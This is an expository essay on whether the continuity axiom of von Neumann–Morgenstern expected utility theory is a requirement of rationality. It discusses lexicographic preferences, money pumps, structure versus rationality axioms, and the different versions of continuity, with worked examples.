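# Is the continuity axiom a requirement of rationality?

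## What does the continuity axiom say, and who breaks it?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it does not know what its options will lead to. The theory gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks each option by its expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. It is not obvious why anyone should choose this way rather than favour the option with the least bad worst case, or the one most likely to turn out tolerably. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the answer that decision theorists still rely on. Starting from preferences rather than numbers, they proved that an agent whose preferences obey four conditions, or axioms, already ranks its options by expected utility, even if it never calculates it.

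The four axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity, also called the Archimedean axiom, rules out any outcome so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it settles a choice. Some people accept the other three axioms but not this one, because they think a small gain never justifies risking certain outcomes, however low the odds. Death is the usual example.

### Prospects and the four axioms

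Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a short book defending all four axioms, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A prospect assigns a probability to each final outcome. Economists usually call prospects lotteries. A sure outcome is a prospect that assigns probability 1 to a single final outcome.

Some notation saves a lot of words. ApC is the prospect that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, where A and C may themselves be prospects. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ∼ Y that it is indifferent between them, and X ≿ Y that one or the other holds. The axioms are these:

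- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two prospects: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- *Transitivity.* If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that ApC ≻ B ≻ AqC.

A coin flip illustrates Independence. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets X or Y, whichever it chose beforehand. If it lands tails, the agent gets Z regardless of its choice. Z should therefore have no bearing on the choice, and an agent that prefers X to Y should still choose X.

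Continuity has two halves. Begin with A for certain and stir in a risk of C. The first half requires that some risk be small enough to leave the gamble better than B. Now begin with C for certain and stir in a chance of A. The second half requires that some chance be small enough to leave the gamble worse than B. (Textbooks word the axiom in several ways, which are not quite interchangeable.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent's preferences over these satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

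X ≿ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability that X gives outcome o, and the sums run over all outcomes. Results of this form, which match a set of axioms with the maximising of some quantity, go by the name of representation theorems. The function u is unique except for its zero and its unit, much as with scales of temperature: au + b does the same work for any positive a and any b.

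### What Continuity contributes to the proof

Continuity makes it possible to assign utilities to outcomes. The short proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* begins with the best outcome, A, and the worst, C. For any outcome B in between, the gamble ApC goes from worse than B to better than B as p rises from 0 to 1, because the agent gets C at p = 0 and A at p = 1. By Continuity, the gamble is exactly as good as B at some value of p along the way. There is only one such value because, by Independence, every increase in p improves the gamble. That value is the utility of B, on a scale where C has utility 0 and A has utility 1.

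The gamble cannot jump from worse than B to better than B without the agent being indifferent between them at some probability. If it did jump, at some probability p*, then Ap*C would be either better or worse than B. If Ap*C were better, Continuity, applied to Ap*C, B and C, implies that the agent could accept a little more risk of C and still have something better than B. The jump would then have come below p*, which contradicts the supposition. A parallel argument rules out Ap*C being worse than B, so the agent must be indifferent between Ap*C and B.

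The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam has a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has a utility of 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's utility to Cardiff's.

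The rest of the proof is substitution. In a prospect that gives X with probability a and Y otherwise, X and Y can each be replaced by the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds equally good. Given the other axioms, Independence ensures that the agent is indifferent to this exchange. The result is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best is a·u(X) + (1 − a)·u(Y). The agent wants that chance to be as high as possible, and it equals the expected utility of the original prospect.

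Without Continuity, the argument fails at its first step. For some B, there may be no p that makes the gamble exactly as good as B, and so no number to assign to B.

### Pessimists and optimists

An agent can violate the axiom by failing either half. If no p makes ApC better than B, then B is at least as good as every such gamble. B cannot be exactly as good as any of them, because Independence would then make a gamble with a slightly higher p better than B, which we have ruled out. So the agent prefers B to ApC for every p below 1. This is a pessimist violation, in which no risk of C, however small, is worth taking to get A instead of B. By the same reasoning, an agent that fails the other half prefers ApC to B for every p above 0. This is an optimist violation, in which any chance of A, however small, is worth giving up B for. Gustafsson shows that these are the only ways to violate continuity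 while satisfying the other three axioms.

His example of the pessimist kind goes back to the economist Armen Alchian. You prefer two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but you will not accept any chance of sudden death to get the second candy bar.

A slightly more abstract agent is easier to calculate with. It describes every outcome by a pair of numbers, (survival, money), where survival is 1 if the agent lives and 0 if it dies. It ranks prospects by expected survival, which is the probability of living, and compares expected money only when two prospects tie on survival. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic, after the way a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second letter only when the first letters match.

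Let A = (1, 2), B = (1, 1) and C = (0, 0). The agent lives in both A and B and has more money in A, so A ≻ B. It dies in C, so B ≻ C. The gamble between A and C has the expected values

ApC = p·(1, 2) + (1 − p)·(0, 0) = (p, 2p).

B gives a survival probability of 1, while ApC gives p. So the agent prefers B to ApC for every p below 1, which is a pessimist violation. At p = 0.999999, the gamble gives (0.999999, 1.999998). The agent turns it down even though it nearly doubles the expected money for a one-in-a-million risk of death.

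The same agent is also an optimist, given other options. Let A = (1, 0) (live penniless), B = (0, 1) (die and leave some money) and C = (0, 0) (die and leave none). Again A ≻ B ≻ C. This time ApC = (p, 0), which beats (0, 1) on survival for every p above 0. A dying patient with these preferences would spend the whole estate on a treatment that works one time in a billion. The same rule makes the agent cautious when the sure option secures survival and reckless when the sure option means death.

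Such an agent differs from one that puts a very high but finite price on its life. Suppose an agent values survival at W units of money, so that its utility is W·survival + money. In the first example, B then has utility W + 1 and the gamble has expected utility p·(W + 2), so this agent takes the gamble as soon as the risk of death falls below 1/(W + 2). If W is a million, it accepts a risk of just under one in a million. A larger W lowers this threshold but never to zero, so the agent satisfies Continuity for any finite W.

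The lexicographic agent passes the other three tests. Its preferences are complete because any two pairs of numbers can be ranked, with ties allowed. For Transitivity, if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X has higher survival than Z whenever survival decided at least one of those comparisons. Otherwise all three tie on survival and X has the most money. In both cases it prefers X to Z, and ties are transitive too. For Independence, if x, y and z are the expected pairs of X, Y and Z, then mixing with Z turns x into p·x + (1 − p)·z and y into p·y + (1 − p)·z. The difference between the mixtures is p·(x − y). Because p is positive, the differences in survival and money keep their signs, and any that were zero stay zero. So the mixed comparison is decided by the same quantity as the original, and in the same direction.

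Economists have modelled such agents. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe John Chipman's model of an investor who minimises the probability of ruin and, among portfolios with equal probability of ruin, maximises expected wealth. Chipman also considered an investor who puts the chance of reaching some target wealth above everything else, and offered this as an explanation of why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

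*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) brings the idea to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to collect numerical rewards. Its "Safety First" axiom introduces an outcome so bad that any probability of it, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes. In the paper's toy planning problem, the best policy gives up a high reward for a safer route, and pursues the reward only where both routes are equally safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites philosophers who defend lexicographic utility as a reading of the precautionary principle, the rule that policymakers should err on the side of caution when catastrophe is possible.

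### Utility with ranked components

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that an agent who satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and Independence (taken to cover indifference as well as preference) still maximises expected utility, but the utility has several components, ranked by priority. The agent compares two prospects by the expected value of the first component and moves down the list only to break exact ties.

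The (survival, money) agent is therefore typical of those who give up only Continuity. When the list has one component, the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. With n possible outcomes, the list never needs more than n − 1 components. Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that starts with a utility function that never contradicts the agent's preferences, though it may leave some pairs of prospects tied. A second function then does the same for the preferences among the tied pairs, and so on. Each round lowers the dimension of what is left, so the process has to stop. With infinitely many outcomes it may not stop, and the list may have to be infinite.

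The components are a little less fixed than an ordinary utility, because adding any multiple of a higher component to a lower one doesn't change the agent's preferences. If the agent above counted "money plus five times survival" as its second goal, it would make all the same choices. The second goal matters only between prospects with equal survival, and the extra term is the same for those prospects.

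Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves briefly considered lexicographic utility in the 1947 edition of their book, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) go further than Hausner by dropping Completeness along with Continuity, and they still recover a generalised form of expected utility. Independence is the main reason an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and Continuity allows the result to be expressed as a single number.

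### What would make an axiom a requirement?

If an agent can break Continuity and remain this orderly, what could be wrong with it? For the other axioms, the money pump is a well-known way to answer such a question. Gustafsson retells the first published example, from 1955, about a candidate for a university job. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate's preferences are circular. He prefers A to B and B to C, each time for more prestige at slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because it pays much more.

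The candidate starts with A. The dean offers to exchange it for C for $20, and the candidate accepts. He then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has the contract he started with and $60 less. Gustafsson calls this a souring of A, a version that is certainly worse in one respect the candidate cares about and the same in every other.

A candidate who foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first exchange. Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent who knows in advance exactly what offers it will face would pay for something it could have kept for free. He constructs arguments that he thinks meet this standard against cyclic preferences and against violations of Completeness, Transitivity and Independence. For Continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument",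 because strict priorities do not by themselves lead an agent into a sure loss.

Such arguments are meant to show that an axiom is a requirement of rationality, so that anyone who violates it makes a mistake, whatever they want. The candidate's mistake is in how his preferences fit together, not in liking prestige or money, and the result is bad by the standard of his own preferences. If Continuity is such a requirement, the (survival, money) agent makes the same kind of mistake, and caring a great deal about staying alive does not excuse it.

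An axiom can also be read as a description of how people behave, which evidence can refute. Many people violate Independence, for example. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The two choices differ only in a 66% chance of $2,400, which both options contain in the first case and neither contains in the second, so Independence rules out holding both preferences. The economist Maurice Allais introduced the problem in the early 1950s, and it is strong evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose. It doesn't settle whether people who choose this way are irrational, which decision theorists still dispute.

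Theorists may also adopt an axiom because it makes the mathematics easier. Blume and colleagues report the suspicion that theorists adopted Continuity for reasons "more of mathematical convenience than behavioral validity". On that view, an agent that breaks the axiom makes no error, but modeling its preferences requires a list of numbers for each option instead of a single real number.

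## Is continuity a norm or an assumption that makes measurement possible?

The suspicion that Continuity is only a mathematical convenience rests on a distinction that the philosopher Patrick Suppes drew in the 1950s. Suppes (1956), in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, separated rationality axioms, which any reflective person should satisfy, from structure axioms, which limit the situations a theory can handle. His example is a bread distributor who must order tomorrow's loaves tonight. Grocers buy less when it rains, so the distributor's profit depends on the weather:

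| Order | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 700 loaves | $21.00 | $21.00 |
| 800 loaves | $19.00 | $24.00 |
| 900 loaves | $17.00 | $26.50 |

The main structure axiom in Suppes's theory requires that for any two decisions there be a third whose consequence, whatever the weather, lies halfway in value between theirs. If the distributor values only profit, and values every dollar equally, the decision halfway between ordering 700 loaves and 900 would earn $19 in the rain and $23.75 in dry weather. Ordering 800 earns $19 and $24, so it doesn't qualify, and he has no other options. Yet he may still be maximising expected profit, as he would be if he put the chance of rain at 58% and ordered 800 loaves. Suppes was reluctant to call him irrational "because an insufficient number of decisions is available to him", and preferred to say that the theory doesn't apply.

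Suppes's theory also contains an Archimedean axiom. It concerns two decisions, f and g, that are far apart in value, and two others, f′ and g′, that are close together. Replacing g with the decision halfway between f and g halves the first gap, and repeating this step halves it again. The axiom requires that finitely many halvings make the first gap no larger than the gap between f′ and g′. If the gaps are 16 and 1, four halvings are enough.

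Suppes would class this as a structure axiom in a theory that doesn't guarantee halfway decisions, because the halving may stop when no halfway decision is available. In his own theory, which guarantees them, he counted it as a rationality axiom, since there it can fail only because of how the agent values things. The (survival, money) agent violates it in this way. If f is certain life and g is certain death, repeated halving reduces the difference in the chance of survival to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the agent ranks even a one-in-a-trillion difference above any sum of money. Adding more options would therefore not make the agent satisfy the axiom.

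### What "technical" can mean

Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, counts the Archimedean condition among the "more technical conditions" and does not spell it out for every theorem. Whether continuity deserves that label depends on what makes an axiom technical. It might be that the axiom asserts that something exists, that agents could have real-valued expected utilities without satisfying it, that nobody has a reason to obey it, or that leaving it out would make little difference.

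| Axiom | Does it assert existence? | Does real-valued expected utility entail it? | Is there a reason to obey it? | What goes if it alone goes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | Yes | Weak: people can suspend judgement | The single utility function; a set of them takes its place |
| Transitivity | No | Yes | Strong: cycles invite sure losses | Any utility function |
| Independence | No | Yes | Fairly strong, despite Allais's cases | The weighting of utilities by probability |
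| Continuity | Yes | Yes | Disputed | The single number for each prospect; a ranked list takes its place |

Continuity requires that certain probabilities p and q exist, whereas Completeness, Transitivity and Independence only constrain whatever prospects there happen to be. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, turned this kind of contrast into a test, on which a pure axiom of rationality is one that, if it holds for a set of options, still holds after one deletes some of them. Transitivity and Completeness pass, because deleting options cannot create a violation among the rest.

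Continuity fails the test as it stands. Suppose an agent's utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. If every gamble between A and C is available, the one with a 95% chance of A is better than B for this agent and the one with a 50% chance is worse, as Continuity requires. If only the 50% gamble is available, no gamble between A and C is better than B, so the axiom fails even though the agent's tastes haven't changed.

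This resembles the bread distributor's predicament, except that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't allow such deletions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theorem assumes a set of lotteries closed under mixture: if X and Y are in the set, so is every gamble between them. This is the structural assumption, and it is a strong one, because nobody ever faces so many options. Given this assumption, Continuity passes a version of Suppes's test restricted to sets closed under mixture, because any such set that contains A and C also contains every gamble between them. Suppes noticed that purity can depend on which sets are considered. The requirement that a ranking have a top member still holds after deletions from any finite set, but it fails for the fractions from 0 to 1 once 1 is deleted, because there is then no largest member.

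*Foundations of Measurement* (1971), a treatise by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky on representing qualitative comparisons with numbers, uses a stricter definition of "structural". According to *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022), the treatise calls an axiom structural if it excludes cases that the numerical representation would allow. The treatise's example is solvability, which requires that certain equations between options have solutions. Suppose someone ranks bundles of two goods by their total quantity, where the first good comes in any amount and the second only in rational amounts. No quantity of the second good alone matches √2 units of the first, so solvability fails even though total quantity is a valid utility function for this ranking.

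Continuity excludes no one whom expected utility could describe. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and u(A) > u(B) > u(C). Let

t = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

The number t lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there are probabilities both above and below it. ApC is better than B for every p above t and worse for every p below it. So every agent with a real-valued expected utility over such a set satisfies Continuity, which makes the axiom a necessary condition of the representation and not a structural one in the strict sense.

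Continuity asserts existence, but it can still be necessary in this way because the closure condition already supplies the gambles. Continuity only restricts how the agent may rank them.

Leonard Savage's theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, has an axiom, P6, that combines an assumption about how finely states can be divided with a condition on preferences. It requires that if an agent prefers g to f, it can divide the possible states of the world so finely that replacing the outcome of either option in any one part with any outcome X, however terrible, would not change the preference. Suppes and the Stanford Encyclopedia both class P6 as structural. Someone who distinguishes only rain from no rain may violate it just because those two states are too coarse. But the (survival, money) agent violates it even if it can divide the states ever more finely by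 tossing a coin for ever, because death on a single sequence of a thousand tosses would reverse any preference about money. Richard Jeffrey's theory separates the two requirements, with one condition that propositions can always be divided further and another that preferences are continuous.

### Reasons to obey, and the cost of doing without

Bradley thinks that Completeness "cannot plausibly be said to be a requirement of rationality", since people often have no view about two options and sometimes ought to wait for more information. He and many others replace it with a weaker requirement, coherent extendibility, which says that it should be possible to fill the gaps in one's preferences without breaking the other rules. This would also excuse the distributor, whose preferences over three orders fit into a larger, well-behaved ranking, but not the (survival, money) agent. That agent already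 has a preference about every gamble, so any extension would contain the violation.

So if extendibility must preserve Continuity, this agent does not satisfy it. The usual arguments for the other axioms do not settle whether extendibility must preserve Continuity. Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, starts from principles about how to choose in decision trees, where choices and chance events follow one another. These principles yield a preference ordering that satisfies Independence, but he has to add continuity as a further assumption.

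Dropping the continuity axiom has consequences whether or not rationality requires it. Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, proved that without it a finite game between two players with opposed interests may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither player would want to depart from. In a small example, Anna chooses Top or Bottom and Ben chooses Left or Right. The table gives Anna's payoffs. She ranks them lexicographically, and Ben wants her to do as badly as possible on the same ranking.

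| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Suppose Anna plays Top with probability x. If x is above zero, Ben plays Right to deny her any chance of the first good, and she gets (0, 1 − x). She therefore wants x to be as small as possible without being zero, because at zero Ben switches to Left and she gets nothing. Since there is no smallest positive number, Anna has no best strategy. If she valued the first good at W units of the second, for any finite W, she would play Top with probability 1/(W + 1) and the game would have a solution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of games on the theorem that every such game has a solution, so their book relies on the axiom for much more than defining utility.

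Measurement theorists have had a similar surprise with solvability. Ghosh and colleagues quote Duncan Luce and Louis Narens, who wrote in 1983 that they had once thought weakening it "was largely a technical matter" and now knew this to be false. (Continuity can also have consequences for behaviour when it is combined with other assumptions, which *The Continuity Postulate* (2021) investigates.)

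None of this makes Anna irrational. A theory can lose a theorem because the theorem was false of some reasonable people.

### Can a merely technical axiom bind anyone?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern discussed utility mainly in qualitative terms in the first edition of their book and added the axiomatic proof as an appendix to the second. They defended Continuity only briefly, calling it plausible that one can make the influence of any outcome, however desirable, as weak as one likes by giving it a small enough chance. This begs the question against anyone who thinks that some outcomes keep their influence at any probability above zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also knew of the lexicographic alternative.

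Later writers are divided, sometimes within a single text. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls Continuity and Independence compelling constraints on rational preference, while granting that both have detractors. It argues intuitively that Continuity makes an agent's evaluations "appropriately sensitive" to probabilities. But the (survival, money) agent is already very sensitive to probabilities, at least to those of survival, so the argument depends entirely on what "appropriately" means. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the field up to 1980, refers to structural axioms that "facilitate mathematical derivations", and Continuity might be counted among them.

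Anyone who treats Continuity as an assumption that makes measurement possible can argue that its only purpose is to let theorists measure preferences with real numbers. They can add that nobody has a duty to have measurable preferences, so someone who violates the axiom does nothing wrong.

The premise about duty is hard to fault. A mountaineer deciding whether to risk the summit has no duty to have preferences that a utility function can represent. It is also not clear that measurement suffers much without the axiom. Hausner's ranked lists of utilities measure the preferences of agents who reject it. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) obtains another representation for preferences that are continuous only over part of their range. In *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms*, Mundy (1987) derives the basic properties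 of scales without an Archimedean axiom, even for physical quantities such as length, and concludes that there is no physical basis for postulating one.

The weak premise is the one about the axiom's only job. Real numbers by themselves do not require Continuity. Take a pessimist who will run no risk of C to get A instead of B. Give each gamble ApC the number p, for every p below 1, and give B the number 2 and A the number 3. These numbers rank B and all the gambles between A and C correctly. According to Luce and Narens (1981), such a numbering exists for a complete and transitive ranking if and only if some finite or countable set of options is dense in it, which means, roughly, that a list of options is enough to separate all the others. If the agent considers only outcomes A, B and C and probabilities that are fractions, all its prospects fit on a list, and a numbering exists for the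 lot. (With every real probability allowed, its ranking is too rich for one.)

The numbers above do not average, though. A coin flip between A and C has the number 0.5, while the average of 3 and 0 is 1.5. No other choice of numbers would average either, because B's number would have to be higher than every average of A's and C's but lower than A's. Continuity adds that the numbers can also serve as rates of exchange. Any difference in value, however large, must be worth risking for any other, however small, at some probability. In Bradley's words, "everything can be traded off if the probabilities are right."

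That is a claim about value, and theorists' motives for adopting the condition don't bear on whether agents have reason to obey it. Jeffrey, for example, wrote of a different axiom in his own theory, "The axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him and then offers a reason why any reasonable person would satisfy that axiom anyway.

The argument from "merely technical" therefore fails, but its failure does little to help defenders of Continuity. Because the axiom has content, it needs a defence. It forbids people to put survival strictly above money, which is especially hard to justify in a theory that is supposed to leave people's values alone. Defenders can answer that Independence has content too, as Allais's cases show. But they can point to arguments from decision trees and money pumps for Independence, and they need comparable arguments for Continuity.

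Another option is to keep the theory but narrow its scope. *VNM expected utility theory*, an online essay, suggests reading "preference" in the theorem as strong preference relative to the outcomes at stake, so that "indifference" means not caring enough to sacrifice any likelihood of the important things. On this reading, the (survival, money) agent satisfies all four axioms when survival is at stake, and its expected utility is its chance of survival. But the agent then counts as indifferent between one dollar and a million when its chance of survival is the same, although it plainly prefers the million.

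## Which version of the axiom is in question?

Decision theorists use the name "Continuity" for several conditions, so anyone who defends it has to say which one they mean. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, find no standard version and observe that theorists adopt whichever one suits the result they want to prove. The table lists the main versions, and its last column gives what each implies if preferences are complete and transitive but may violate Independence.

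| Version | What it requires | What it implies without Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Archimedean | If A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble ApC is better than B and some gamble AqC is worse | None of the others |
| Solvability | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then B ∼ ApC for some p strictly between 0 and 1 | None of the others |
| Mixture continuity | For all X, Y and Z, the probabilities p at which XpY ≿ Z form a closed set, and so do those at which Z ≿ XpY | Archimedean and solvability |
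| Topological continuity | If X ≻ Y, every prospect close enough to X is better than Y, and X is better than every prospect close enough to Y | Mixture continuity, and so the two above it |
| Small-event continuity (Savage's P6) | If g ≻ f, the agent can divide the states so finely that changing either option's outcome in any one part leaves the preference intact | Not comparable, because the options come without given probabilities |

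The Archimedean version is the axiom stated at the outset. Mixture continuity, which comes from a 1953 paper by I. N. Herstein and John Milnor, requires the set of probabilities p at which XpY is at least as good as Z to be closed, meaning that it contains its own limits. So if XpY is at least as good as Z when p is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, it must also be at least as good as Z when p is 1. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, for any complete and transitive ranking, topological continuity implies mixture continuity, and mixture continuity implies the Archimedean condition.

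If Independence also holds and there are finitely many outcomes, the first four versions are equivalent. The Archimedean version then guarantees an expected utility function, and the expected utility of XpY changes smoothly as p changes. Solvability is no weaker than the Archimedean version, because a pessimist or optimist violation leaves no p at which B and ApC tie. P6 is not equivalent to the others, because an expected utility maximiser can violate it by distinguishing too few states.

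### Breaking one version and keeping another

Without Independence, even a simple ranking can satisfy some versions of the axiom and violate another. Imagine a hospital that approves an operation if the patient has at least a 99% chance of survival, refuses it otherwise, and makes no finer distinctions. It has only two grades, so it never ranks three prospects A ≻ B ≻ C, and the Archimedean condition and solvability hold trivially. Mixture continuity fails because the hospital ranks an operation with a 98.9%, 98.99% or 98.999% chance of survival no higher than certain death, but ranks one with a 99% chance higher.

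Now take an anxious patient who recognises three grades: certain survival, certain death, and everything in between. Any gamble between life and death is exactly as good to this patient as any other, so solvability holds. The Archimedean condition fails, because no gamble is better than the rest, however likely survival is. (An agent that liked rational chances of survival best, certain death next and irrational chances least would satisfy the Archimedean condition but not solvability. Nobody has such preferences.)

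If the hospital and the patient are making a mistake, they are ignoring differences in probability, which Independence already forbids. The hospital prefers certain survival to certain death, but if each has a 50% chance of being replaced by death, it is indifferent between them. The preferences of agents who ignore all probabilities below some cut-off change abruptly in a similar way, and which half of Continuity these agents violate depends on whether they also ignore the cut-off probability itself.

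When there are infinitely many outcomes, topological continuity can fail even if Independence holds, because topological continuity depends on which prospects count as close. Zimper and Assa (2019), in *Preferences over rich sets of random variables*, argue that the choice of what counts as close has behavioural meaning, since it fixes which payoffs the agent perceives as similar. Suppose two payoffs count as close if they are very likely to be nearly equal. Consider a gamble that pays $200, except for a 1-in-n chance of losing $(100n − 200). With n = 1,000, that is a 0.1% chance of losing $99,800. The average payoff is $100 whatever n is, so an agent who dislikes all risk finds $100 for certain at least as good as any of these gambles. But as n grows, the gambles get closer to $200 for certain. Topological continuity then implies that the agent finds $100 at least as good as $200. Zimper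 and Assa prove in general that an agent with this notion of similarity cannot be averse to all risk if its preferences are complete over a rich enough set of payoffs and satisfy even half of the axiom.

An expected utility maximiser also breaks topological continuity if its utilities have no upper limit. A 1-in-n chance of a prize with utility n² has an expected utility of n, so for every n above 1 the agent prefers it to a sure gain with utility 1, even though the chance of winning anything shrinks towards zero as n grows. The agent still satisfies the Archimedean condition, solvability and mixture continuity. It would be odd to call it irrational merely for this violation, since expected utility theory, which Continuity is supposed to support, requires these preferences.

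### How little is enough

Given Independence, a much weaker condition can replace the first four versions. Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, proposes an axiom called Indifferent Points. With three outcomes, it requires only that the agent be indifferent between at least one pair of different prospects. If the prospects are represented as points in a triangle with the three outcomes at its corners, Independence implies that the agent is indifferent between all prospects on the line through that pair, and between all prospects on any parallel line. Prospects get steadily better from one line to the next, as they do for an expected utility maximiser.

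The (survival, money) agent fails this test. Over the outcomes (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 0), it is indifferent between two prospects only if they have the same expected survival and the same expected money. Two such prospects give every outcome the same probability, so the agent is never indifferent between different prospects. An agent that valued survival at a million units of money would be indifferent between countless pairs of different prospects.

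With more than three outcomes, a single tie is not enough. If (1, 0) is also possible, the (survival, money) agent is indifferent between (1, 1) for certain and a coin flip between (1, 2) and (1, 0), because both guarantee survival and have the same expected amount of money. For four outcomes, the axiom therefore requires three equally good prospects that do not lie on one line. In general, n + 1 outcomes require n equally good prospects that span a surface dividing the space of prospects in two.

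Without Independence, Indifferent Points is weaker than solvability, mixture continuity or topological continuity. Bauch describes an agent who is indifferent between all prospects that give one particular outcome a probability of exactly 1/2, but has strict priorities everywhere else. This agent satisfies Indifferent Points but violates all the established versions of the axiom.

Another weakening requires only that, for any two outcomes other than the worst, the agent would trade chances of one for chances of the other at some rate, with the worst outcome taking up the remaining probability. This is enough for expected utility even if one replaces Independence with two of its consequences: that mixing two prospects with the worst outcome never changes their order, and that a mixture of two unequal prospects always ranks strictly between them.

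### The would-be champion

Theorists can also make up for a weaker independence axiom with a stronger continuity axiom. Herstein and Milnor required only that if X ∼ Y, then a coin flip between X and Z is as good as a coin flip between Y and Z. This was enough because they assumed mixture continuity instead of the Archimedean condition.

An example from an online discussion of the axiom shows what happens when both axioms are weak. Someone wants only that there be some chance of their becoming heavyweight champion of the world. Let f(X) be 1 if prospect X gives the title any probability above zero, and 0 otherwise, and suppose the agent ranks prospects by f. Since f is a number, the ranking is complete and transitive. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the mixture XpZ contains a chance of the title whenever X or Z does, so

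f(XpZ) = max(f(X), f(Z)).

A weak form of Independence requires that if X ≿ Y, then XpZ ≿ YpZ. The agent satisfies this condition because if f(X) ≥ f(Y), then max(f(X), f(Z)) ≥ max(f(Y), f(Z)).

The strict form, which is the version included in the four axioms, has ≻ in place of ≿. Let X and Z both be the title for certain, and let Y be no title for certain. Then f(X) = 1 and f(Y) = 0, so X ≻ Y. But f(XpZ) and f(YpZ) are both 1, so the agent is indifferent between the mixtures and violates the strict form.

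This agent's preferences satisfy the Archimedean version of Continuity. Like the hospital, the agent sorts prospects into only two grades, so there are never three prospects A ≻ B ≻ C for the axiom to apply to. The preferences do violate mixture continuity, because a chance p of the title is as good as the title itself for every p above 0, but not at p = 0.

The would-be champion therefore satisfies Completeness, Transitivity, the Archimedean condition and weak Independence but does not maximise expected utility, since an expected-utility maximiser would prefer a larger chance of the title to a smaller one. The agent also satisfies a version of Independence that Gustafsson discusses, on which preferring X to Y rules out only the reverse preference between the mixtures. The example illustrates why, as he notes, this version is too weak to replace the strict one in the standard theorem.

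Suppose the agent also cares about money, but only as a tie-breaker. Any chance of the title then outweighs any sum of money, which is an optimist violation of the Archimedean condition. Even weak Independence now fails. The agent prefers a chance of the title with no money to $10 with no chance of the title. If each option is mixed with the title for certain, both mixtures contain a chance of the title, so the agent reverses its preference and chooses the one with the $10.

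The would-be champion seems foolish because one chance in a billion is as good to them as certainty. The (survival, money) agent does not have this defect, because it prefers every increase in its chance of survival, as strict Independence guarantees. So the would-be champion is no argument against strict priorities. However, this reply relies on strict Independence, which takes more assumptions to defend than the version that the would-be champion satisfies. Gustafsson's money pump for strict Independence assumes Completeness, Transitivity and the principle that making one possible outcome of a prospect worse makes the whole prospect worse. His argument for the other version needs none of these.

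### Continuity and indecision

Some seemingly harmless versions of Continuity can also force an agent's preferences to be complete, meaning that the agent can compare every pair of options. Schmeidler (1971) showed this in a two-page note, *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*. As Giarlotta and Watson (2020) restate it in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, the theorem concerns transitive preferences, at least one of them strict, over a connected set of options (roughly, one that does not fall into separate pieces). Such preferences are complete if, for any given option, the options at least as good as it and the options at most as good as it each form a closed set, and the strictly better options and the strictly worse options each form an open set.

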